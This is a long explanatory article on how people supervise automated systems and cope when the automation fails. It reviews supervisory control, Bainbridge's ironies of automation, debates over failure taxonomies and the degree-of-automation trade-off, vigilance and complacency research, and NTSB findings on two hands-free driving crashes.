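# Human supervision of automated systems when the automation fails

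## What supervisors of automation do and what counts as a breakdown

People who supervise automation oversee a machine that runs a process by itself, and step in when it cannot handle a situation. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room operators supervise power stations and chemical plants, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves part of the time. Remote staff supervise fleets of driverless taxis, and software engineers increasingly supervise AI agents that write and run code. In all of these jobs, the machine controls the process from moment to moment, while a person sets the goals, watches, and is responsible for the result.

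Most research on supervising automation belongs to human factors, a field between engineering and psychology that studies how people and equipment work together. Much of the evidence comes from accidents in which the automation failed or did something nobody wanted, and the people in charge noticed late or could not regain control.

### Supervisory control and its five roles

Human supervision of an automated system is usually called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the name by comparing the supervisor to a manager of people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the computer "closes the loop", which means that it measures the process, compares the measurement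 with the target, acts, and measures again, with no person in between. A looser sense also covers computers that only condense data for a display or expand a command into detailed steps. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's job into five roles. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) lists them as planning the action, teaching the computer, monitoring the automation, intervening if it fails or meets conditions it cannot handle, and learning from the experience.

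Suppose an operator in a chemical plant has to heat a tank of liquid to 80 °C, hold it there for an hour and cool it again, using a computer that controls the steam valve. Before the batch starts, the operator plans how fast to heat the liquid, what temperature is too high and what to do if the steam supply drops. The operator then teaches the computer by entering the heating curve and alarm limits. While the batch runs, the operator monitors it by comparing the measured temperature with the curve, and occasionally adjusts a setting by a degree. Forty minutes in, the temperature keeps rising although the computer has commanded the valve to close. The operator intervenes by switching the controller to manual and shutting a hand valve further up the steam line. Afterwards, the operator learns that the valve had stuck after standing idle over the weekend, and adds a valve test to the plan for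 every Monday batch.

These roles repeat at different speeds. The operator constantly alternates between watching and making small adjustments, instructs the computer again after each intervention, and may take a long time to apply a lesson to the plan. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six functions because it separates diagnosing a problem from intervening. That separation can be useful in the tank example, because a rising temperature could also come from a bad sensor or from heat that the chemicals themselves give off, and shutting off the steam would fix neither.

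The person's share of each role differs between systems. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in nuclear plants, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in an extreme abnormality. The operators must then take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

Sheridan and Nadler, who reviewed 37 accidents in aviation, process control and other fields, argue that automation changes a person's role from hands-on control to supervision but does not remove the person from the system. They consider the underlying problem to be the common hope that fewer people in the system will mean fewer human errors. Bainbridge (1983) had worked out the consequences of this change in role two decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants.

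Designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to design them out of the system. But designers also make errors, and those errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators are also left with the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have planned any support for them.

The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch whether the automation is working correctly and, if it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over means stabilizing the process by hand and finding the fault, which require both skills that fade without use and knowledge of the current state of the process. Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and decisions about where the process is heading than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build,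 and Bainbridge observes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from the computer doesn't have that time and must base any quick action on minimal information.

An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, and the process then needs unusual actions. So the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment.

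Human factors researchers use two terms for this condition. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A supervisor is *out of the loop* after losing track of the process because the machine has been running it. A China Airlines flight in February 1985, which Sheridan and Nadler summarise, illustrates both. Near the end of a tiring flight from Taipei, a Boeing 747's rightmost engine failed and the aircraft began to roll right. The autopilot tried to roll it left. The pilot, hands off the controls and busy with the diagnosis, missed the few signs that it was doing so: a control wheel turned to the left, some sideslip and falling speed. Nothing on the instruments showed that the autopilot was reaching its limit. The right wing dropped and the aircraft pitched down, and the pilot regained control only at 9,500 feet. Full awareness would have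 meant seeing the turned wheel, understanding that the autopilot was compensating for the failed engine, and foreseeing the roll that would follow when it no longer could. Fatigue and forgotten training also contributed to the accident.

Bainbridge argues that monitoring, which looks like the easier half of the job, is in some respects impossible. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

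Even a tireless operator would struggle to check the computer's decisions. If engineers can fully specify those decisions, the computer makes them faster, and takes more variables into account, than a person could check in real time. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But the company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, so the operator's sense of what is acceptable is a poor standard for judging it. Bainbridge calls it a paradox that automation gives the operator a task that only someone in direct control could do.

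*Ironies of Automation* relies on other people's studies of vigilance and process operators, and on a few observations, such as one of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. It reports no experiment of its own. Bainbridge also limits the argument. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically, and then nobody has to take over. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, an operator could not understand the process in time to help, so the response must be automatic. Where engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process at all. Operators who deal with frequent alarms also get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that must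 keep running, give a person some minutes to act, and seldom go wrong, such as an airliner in flight. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### What counts as an automation failure

Researchers who test how people cope with failing automation have to decide what counts as a failure, but for a long time they said little about it. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and that both kinds of definition weaken the models that predict how people will perform when automation fails.

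On the narrow definition, automation fails when part of the automation itself breaks. By that definition, the automation did not fail in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had given the aircraft a system called MCAS to push the nose down near a stall. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), the original version trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds if the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and the sensor for the angle between wing and airflow read above a threshold. It repeated this for as long as those conditions held. On both flights the angle reading was wrong, and MCAS responded to it as its designers had specified.

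That verdict is hard to accept from a pilot's point of view. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators care about function, so if they lose the automation's support or it behaves wrongly, they consider it to have failed, wherever the fault lies. They add that a person watching the angle signal would have seen it stay high from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and would have concluded that the sensor was faulty. MCAS could not make that inference, and the pilots' instruments did not show the signal. In their rejoinder to critics, Skraaning and Jamieson complain that some designers cynically invoke the narrow definition to claim that their automation hasn't failed.

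The broad definition includes too much. As Cooke describes it in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, it counts any human misconception about automation as an automation failure. In 2017, Angelia Sebok and Christopher Wickens made a related proposal to include any automation behaviour that the operator did not expect. A power cut in the controller and a trainee's misreading of a working controller would then be the same kind of event, and two laboratories could both report on "automation failure" after studying unrelated things. The aim was a definition broad enough to cover what happens in real plants and cockpits, yet specific enough for researchers to agree on what an experiment is about.

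Their answer is a taxonomy of failure mechanisms. Three classes cover challenges that automation induces, and a separate class covers the slips and misconceptions of people and organisations. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists the mechanisms in each class. The examples below are flights that the rejoinder sorts into these classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
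|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automatic system gives missing or wrong output because of a programming error, faulty hardware, flawed control logic or loss of power | Ice on the instruments left Midwest Express Flight 490 without a reliable airspeed reading |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation acts on bad input, conflicts with another automatic system, masks a fault elsewhere, or operates outside the conditions it suits | On Air Transat Flight 236 an active automatic system masked the failure of a component |
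| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design keeps operators from seeing, understanding or directing what the automation does | On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 the automatic throttle went into its landing mode unexpectedly and reduced power |
| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People set up, switch or understand the automation wrongly, often because of poor training, heavy workload or unsuitable policies | On Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 somebody switched off the altitude hold by accident |

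Real accidents do not always fit in one row. The rejoinder also classifies the Turkish Airlines crash as a systemic failure, because the automation worked as intended but outside its design basis. It classifies the Midwest Express case as elementary, although an iced-up airspeed instrument seems to fit Skraaning's list of systemic failures, which includes faulty sensors that feed the automation.

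### The dispute over the classes

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* invited responses to the article and received fifteen commentaries. Few writers objected to widening the definition beyond broken components, and none defended the narrow range of failures that most experiments use. The writers disagreed about whether these were the right classes and what to do with them.

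Mica Endsley, who did much to establish the concept of situation awareness, objected that the classes mix causes with effects. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were all working on a landing-gear light when the altitude hold went off, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades. The taxonomy classifies this as a human slip, but Sheridan and Nadler call poor feedback about the state of the automation a major factor. On their reading, losing the altitude hold led to disaster because the design gave the crew no clear signal of it. The same accident can therefore count as a slip or as a fault of interaction design, depending on which part of the chain of events one looks at.

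Skraaning and Jamieson reply that a taxonomy classifies things and does not model their causes. They also distrust linear causal explanations. They group mechanisms by shared characteristics, much as biologists group species. An elementary failure and an interaction breakdown may therefore affect the operator in the same way but belong in separate categories, because the first removes a function and the second reflects weak interaction design. This is a fair defence of a taxonomy meant to help experimenters choose realistic failures, but the taxonomy is less useful to an accident investigator who needs to know what to fix.

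On another point, the response to Endsley concedes that it has no evidence that people respond differently to the different classes. It cites experiments in a nuclear simulator at Halden, Norway, which were to test first whether systemic failures cause trouble for operators at all. The taxonomy may therefore separate events that feel much the same to operators.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, doubts that human factors specialists should spend their effort classifying failures. Mumaw sees their main task as specifying how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is working as designed but heading towards an accident. The crew should be able to tell the automation's state and current targets, what limits its ability to reach them, whether it is nearing an operational boundary, whether its data are valid,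 whether its behaviour is reasonable in the circumstances, and how to intervene. The China Airlines crew, for example, had no sign that the autopilot was close to its limit.

One objection is that this position is unnecessarily self-limiting, and that it is better to understand the recurring mechanisms before choosing a remedy. The two sides seem to disagree less than their tone suggests. A designer will think of displaying data validity only after learning that automation sometimes acts on bad data, which is the kind of fact a catalogue of mechanisms records. Interfaces are also a limited remedy, because a crew can know exactly what the machine is doing and still be unable to stop it.

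Other critics disliked the separate class for human slips. Cooke argues that a wrong idea of the automation may come from its design or from how the maker presents it, as with the name of Tesla's "Autopilot". In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) asks who decides that an expectation has gone unmet: the organisation's own evaluators, the courts or society at large. Chiou also warns that labels influence who gets blamed, and would prefer overlapping labels to mutually exclusive ones, so that one event could bring together the people responsible for training, design and testing. The authors reworded some entries in response but kept the slips separate, partly because such factors are hard to reproduce in a simulator, and partly for fear that "automation failure" would otherwise come to mean any bad outcome involving a machine. Many of their own examples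 fit two classes, so Chiou's overlapping labels look more practical for describing accidents.

### Breakdown of the working relationship

Skraaning and Jamieson use "interaction breakdown" for weaknesses in how designers have arranged the interaction. The term is also used more broadly for any failure of the working relationship, in which what the person expects, knows or can command no longer matches what the machine does. In this broader sense, a breakdown can follow from any class of failure or happen without one. A component can also fail without causing a breakdown, as when the operator of the chemical tank noticed the stuck valve and shut off the steam.

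Cooke describes an experiment by Mustafa Demir and colleagues in which three-person teams took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In some runs, a display lost its location information, and team members worked around this by sharing what they knew. In others, a member of the research staff posing as an artificial teammate misunderstood requests. Only the teams that badgered the supposed machine until it complied overcame this problem. Many gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph, and some participants assumed they were at fault because the artificial intelligence ought to know better. The display and the teammate failed in different ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people's beliefs about what a machine is affect how they respond to its errors.

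Communication between an automated system and its supervisors can fail even when all the equipment works. In the 1990s, the crew of an Airbus A300 off the Florida coast apparently believed that the automatic throttle was holding their speed, but it had disengaged. An indicator had changed from green to amber and a button light had gone out, but neither change caught their attention. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had last set, then stalled. Sheridan and Nadler report no evidence that the throttle system malfunctioned.

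Authority concerns who can command what. In cars with partial driving automation, the driver must watch the road and correct the system's errors. Some of these cars occasionally brake for obstacles that are not there. Van Paassen and colleagues note that the driver is supposed to step in but has no quick way to override the braking. The driver may therefore be unable to correct the error even with a full understanding of the situation.

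Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, regardless of its actual reliability. Operators who trust it too much miss errors, while those who trust it too little spend their time checking low-level functions and, beyond some point, would rather do the task themselves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without one. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

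## Dividing the work between person and machine

A designer could have spared the operators in Ephrath's study the extra checking by letting the computer act on its conclusions and asking them to step in only when the result looked wrong. But the operators would have known less about the process when they had to take it over. Most research on dividing work between people and machines is about this tradeoff.

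*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, says designers automate tasks that people find difficult or that need more precision than a person can achieve. They also automate to reduce workload, human error and staffing. Staffing matters in nuclear power because labour makes up more than half of operating and maintenance costs. People usually keep the tasks that seem to need human judgement because of their consequences, those that would cost too much to automate, and those for which the plant lacks the necessary sensors. They are also the last defence against events the designers did not foresee.

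In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines each do better. His comparison, known as the Fitts list, helps designers decide which tasks to give to each. It works best when every task can be given entirely to a person or a machine, which is true of few tasks in a modern control room.

### Four stages and the authority within them

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates which parts of a task the machine does from how much authority it has in each. It divides the task into four stages, based on how a person handles a problem: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it.

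The machine's authority can vary within each stage. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale for the deciding stage. Near the bottom, the machine offers options. Higher up, it chooses one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the top, it decides and acts alone.

An air traffic controller has to keep aircraft a set distance apart. Suppose two airliners at the same height are converging and will pass too close to each other in eight minutes.

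| Stage | Machine with little authority | Machine with much authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The screen shows every aircraft's position and height | The software hides traffic it classes as irrelevant |
| Analysing it | The software draws the projected paths, and the controller judges whether they conflict | The software predicts the conflict and flags the pair |
| Deciding | The software lists possible turns and climbs | The software picks a left turn for the second aircraft, which goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it |
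| Acting | The software drafts the message, and the controller sends it | The software transmits the instruction straight to the cockpit |

The stages are partly independent. Controllers commonly get a fully automatic conflict warning and work out the solution themselves. But an error in an early stage spreads to the later ones. If the software has hidden a third aircraft, the left turn may look sensible but lead into that aircraft.

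Researchers combine the two dimensions into a *degree of automation*, which is higher if the machine has more authority within a stage or also takes over a later stage. The degree is a ranking, not a quantity, and some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. For example, one conflict tool might predict conflicts very thoroughly but suggest nothing, while another predicts them crudely but lists a few turns to avoid them, and neither can be ranked as more automated.

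Whole cockpits are harder still to place on such a scale. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 critique, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cites a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the other aids in different combinations, and these did not fall in order from less to more automation. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the idea of levels useful, and nobody did. The scheme seems to work better for describing a single function, as experimenters do, than for running a cockpit or a drilling rig.

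### What people lose as the machine does more

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected that more automation should improve results while everything works but worsen them when the automation fails. They called this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree has further to fall.

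Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, giving two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

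| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages are all in the expected direction, but the evidence gets weaker further down the table. The benefit in routine work is clear. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, did not change in four and rose strongly in two. Situation awareness declined in five, did not change in four and improved in two. The awareness measure also combines direct questions about the situation with errors, such as following wrong advice, from which the team inferred poor awareness.

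A tau of −0.34 describes how consistently performance when the automation fails gets worse as automation increases, not how much worse it gets. A tiny loss would count as much as a disastrous one if it were equally consistent, so a designer cannot use these figures to estimate how many more conflicts a controller would miss.

The most useful result for design came from six experiments that compared automation that helps people analyse a situation with automation that helps them choose an action. In these experiments, the tau for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the tau for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The team thinks this is because choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation. A controller must look at the surrounding traffic to pick a turn, but can approve one without looking.

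According to the results listed for each experiment, though, the −0.90 is based on only two of the six, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. Dietrich Manzey, one of the four meta-analysts, was a co-author of both. The explanation is plausible and fits Bainbridge's account of how operators build up a picture of a process by controlling it. But two experiments from closely connected researchers cannot show that the boundary lies in the same place for pilots, controllers and plant operators.

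In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk. The meta-analysis therefore does not support a medium degree of automation as the best general compromise, which some earlier researchers had recommended. It recommends more narrowly that people who may have to take over by hand should keep some part in deciding and acting.

In adaptive automation, the division of work changes with conditions. For example, the machine may take on more of the task when the operator is overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins found that this generally improved performance and people's understanding of the automation. It also helped people recognise failures and recover from them, although the research on this was limited. However, the operator also has to keep track of who is doing what at the moment.

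### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Of the other four, two used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these four separately and found little sign of the trade-off. Only the pilots did better in routine work with more automation.

These four studies are weak evidence for either side. Endsley points out that one had six participants and another only three in each condition. The air traffic study tested 20 experienced controllers with a tool for detecting conflicts, and the meta-analysis scored the study as showing no effect on any measure. Endsley reads it as supporting the trade-off, because the controllers did better with the tool when it worked and tended to do worse with it when it was unreliable. The second difference was well short of statistical significance.

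*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant and its control room. Eight crews each worked with four versions of a computerised procedure system, from one that left the steps to the crew to one that carried out much of the procedure itself. The crews began with a periodic test of the valves that relieve pressure in the plant, and one valve stuck open. They had to quickly close a second valve in the same line, called a block valve, to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. They had to do this again when a further disturbance brought the relief system into use, and again when the reactor later shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve once more.

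The degree of automation had no reliable effect on the crews' workload or on how well or how fast they dealt with the fault. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Yet the operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop in the more automated versions.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, but they don't think this experiment fills the gap. Their main objection is that the failure was in a valve, not the procedure system. In a proper test, the procedure system would have become unavailable or recommended a wrong step. If an aid keeps working, there is no obvious reason for more automation to make a crew worse at handling a fault in the plant.

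Endsley agrees with most of their criticisms but not this one, and considers the stuck valve representative of many real failures. Jamieson and Skraaning say the procedure system could not go on to the next step because the open valve left a precondition unmet. So the crews lost the automation's help at that point, which counts as a failure under the functional definition discussed earlier.

Still, the stuck valve is a mild failure. The first part of the scenario was meant to let the crew see it, and the procedure system gave them no false information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about automation that misleads its supervisor or stops without notice.

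The awareness result is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley adds that operators may have understood the situation by the end of a scenario but not when they needed to. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the valve problem kept recurring, so the crews were not recalling an isolated event, and that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control anyway. They also note that an earlier eye-tracking method, which inspired the questionnaire, agreed moderately with an established measure, but this gives some support only to the eye-tracking method, not to the questionnaire. Their better point is that the meta-analysis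 also used a loose definition of awareness.

They have a stronger case on sample size. An experiment with only eight crews can easily miss a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore added data from two more scenarios in the same series, and the degree of automation still made no significant difference to speed or performance. They estimated that this larger analysis had a 94 per cent chance, known as its statistical power, of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. A large loss of performance in this kind of task now looks unlikely.

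The critics also complain that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether benefits and losses trade off. But their own classification is unclear. A table in their 2018 critique includes what appears to be the same experiment and lists its performance result under routine work, while the 2020 paper counts the result as performance under failure. The task has elements of both, because the automation helps with a plant fault until it can go no further.

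In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), their first reply, Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion and again warned designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. They argue that the lumberjack model predicts an effect everywhere, so its defenders cannot explain away a missing effect by listing special circumstances that might have hidden it. Endsley answers that the model is probabilistic, meaning that more automation makes trouble more likely but not certain. That claim is more believable, but a few small experiments can hardly refute it, and its supporters would need to say how much more likely trouble becomes.

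As further evidence, Endsley attributes 58 per cent of a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents to crews being out of the loop or lacking situation awareness. This shows that experienced professionals have the problem. It can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out all the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

The trade-off also seems to hold in nuclear work. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures for nuclear plants. With the more automated procedures, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness declined.

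The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that people in fairly simple laboratory tasks cope worse with a breakdown when the machine had been doing more for them. The simulator study is good evidence that this does not hold in every setting, but it offers little evidence that trained crews are immune. Designers can sensibly treat the lumberjack effect as a warning to test how the people who will supervise a particular system cope when it stops or gives wrong advice.

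### Choosing by the time available

Keeping people involved in decisions helps only if they have time to decide. The limits Bainbridge sets on the argument about takeover therefore also provide a rule for dividing the work. Under this rule, shutdown is automatic where stopping is simple and inexpensive, a person responds where the process can be left for several minutes, and a reliable automatic system responds where a failure develops within seconds.

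When the time available to respond is between seconds and minutes, Bainbridge allows for operators to use responses they have practised until they need little thought. These can give them time to diagnose the failure, but they require frequent practice in a realistic simulator and a good knowledge of how the system can fail. If there are more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should take some of them.

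A nuclear reactor needs more than one of these answers. Stopping the chain reaction is quick, and an unnecessary shutdown is far less serious than a damaged core, so the protection system does it automatically. The fuel keeps producing heat after the shutdown, so the plant still has to be cooled. Automatic systems start the urgent cooling, and the operators then deal with whatever develops more slowly. The work was divided this way in the simulator scenario, where the reactor shut itself down and the crew had to find and close the block valve.

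An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. In cruise the crew usually has height to spare and often some minutes, so it makes sense to leave an unusual fault to them and to keep them involved enough to handle it. Close to the ground they may have only seconds. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 the automatic throttle reduced power during the approach to landing, when there was little height left to recover. The right division of work can therefore change during a single flight. Collision warnings aboard airliners belong to the middle group. The equipment orders a climb or a descent less than a minute before the aircraft would meet, and the pilots carry out a manoeuvre they have rehearsed.

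A supervisor can respond to a problem only after somebody notices it. The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 had time to correct the plane's slow descent, but they didn't know it was descending. A designer who counts on several minutes for a human response has to subtract the time it takes the person to notice the problem.

Cars fit Bainbridge's rule least well. At 108 kilometres an hour a car travels 30 metres every second, so a steering error can take it out of its lane almost at once. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street but is dangerous in a fast lane of a motorway. Under the rule, such a car needs a reliable automatic response to its own errors, but partial driving automation leaves that response to the driver. The best defence of this arrangement is that drivers are well practised at braking and steering, and that a driver who is already watching the road does not have to work out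 the situation from scratch, but this defence fails if the driver has stopped watching.

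## Watching a machine that seldom fails

The vigilance studies that Bainbridge relied on go back to the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed targets late in their watches. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour than during it. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*, and have since found it in semi-automated train driving, industrial process control and the search for intruders on computer networks. Some think it happens because monotony lets the mind wander, while others think continuous watching is hard work and wears people out.

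Supervisors of automation have a further reason to look away, because an autopilot or plant computer handles nearly every problem itself. Mackworth's volunteers had no such help in spotting double steps.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a simple flight simulation to test how the reliability of automation affects the people monitoring it. Participants kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the system gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to spot the faults it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of faults, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

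After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its misses than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the misses very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied. So the faults were not hard to see, and ordinary vigilance decrement can't explain the result. People did badly when they had other work and the routine's reliability was constant. The experiment was still easier than real life, because the routine failed several times in each half-hour session, while a pilot may go years without a serious failure.

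Distraction by other work also occurs in real incidents. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis of 143 incidents from a US database of aviation safety reports. The most common lapse in situation awareness was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task.

### Complacency or sensible sampling

Parasuraman and colleagues regarded their result as the first experimental evidence of how *complacency* affects performance. Complacency here means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and even an ideal observer would rarely check a system that almost never fails, and so would miss some failures.

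Suppose an operator is steering by hand and must occasionally check an automatic pump. Each check lowers steering accuracy by 1 point. The pump fails once every 100 minutes on average, and the operator loses 8 points for each minute that a failure goes unnoticed.

An operator who checks every *T* minutes loses 1/*T* points per minute to checking. On average, a failure starts halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes, so the expected loss from failures is 0.01 × 8 × *T*/2, or 0.04*T*, points per minute. The total loss is lowest when the two losses are equal, at *T* = 5. In general, the best interval is √(2*c*/*rd*), where *c* is the points lost per check, *r* the failure rate and *d* the points lost per minute of delay.

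Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the operator reports it within two minutes. An ideal operator, who checks every five minutes, will catch 40 per cent of failures.

| Failures | Cost of each unnoticed minute | Best interval between checks | Failures reported within two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 minutes | 8 points | 5 minutes | 40% |
| One per 400 minutes | 8 points | 10 minutes | 20% |
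| One per 100 minutes | 800 points | 30 seconds | 100% |

An operator in the first situation who checks only every 20 minutes is complacent. This operator loses a total of 0.85 points a minute and misses 90 per cent of failures, while the ideal operator loses 0.40 points and misses 60 per cent. A single miss is therefore little help in distinguishing the two. The experimenter can only do so by recording how often each operator checks and comparing that with the best interval. In the third situation, where failures carry a very large penalty, even checking every five minutes would be far too infrequent.

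In the 1993 experiment, participants whose machine varied in reliability caught more failures despite having the same other work, so better monitoring was possible. This partly answers the objection, but the sampling account can explain it too, because it makes sense to check a machine more often if its reliability is known to drop sometimes. The account also predicts the good results when monitoring was the only task, since checking then took no time from other work.

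A better reply is to measure the checking, as Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and a colleague did in 2008 with a simulated process plant in which an automatic aid diagnosed faults. Verifying each diagnosis required a set of readings, and the researchers counted how many of these the participants looked at. Participants generally looked at too few, though those who had seen the aid fail during training looked at more. A sceptic could still ask whether complete verification was worth the time.

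Gawron also describes a 2001 study that bears on the dispute. Forty students filled in a questionnaire on their potential for complacency, then monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored above the median on the questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had checked the automation less in order to concentrate on the manual work, their tracking should have been better. But questionnaire scores also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday mental lapses (0.71), so the questionnaire may simply identify inattentive people.

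Moray and Inagaki's objection holds for any study that counts only missed failures. It is weaker where records show what people were looking at, and some cars now keep such records.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles while using BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, provided they keep watching the road. The drivers were ordinary motorists, unlike the test operator in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated both BlueCruise crashes and reported in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered before impact.

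On the evening of 24 February, the first driver was leaving San Antonio, Texas, and following directions to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in the centre lane. Another driver ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The first driver's Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds at that speed.

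A camera on the steering column recorded the Ford driver's gaze in the last five seconds. The driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The glances at the road total one second, although the NTSB elsewhere gives a total of at most 0.4 seconds.

Each of the three looks at the road in five seconds was too short. The pump example assumed that every check succeeds, but a glance at a road may miss a hazard. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could detect it after less than half a second of viewing. When only one clip in 100 did, they missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards. People are therefore less likely to recognise a hazard when hazards are rare, even if they are looking at the road.

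The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March in Philadelphia. A car had apparently broken down in the left lane of a motorway, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck them at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing both drivers. The monitoring camera recorded the Ford driver's eyes as facing the road throughout the last five seconds. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows a hand holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

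The NTSB blames both crashes partly on overreliance on the automation. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash, where the driver was sober as far as police could tell and knew the system. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of about twice the legal limit and might have hit the cars in an ordinary vehicle too.

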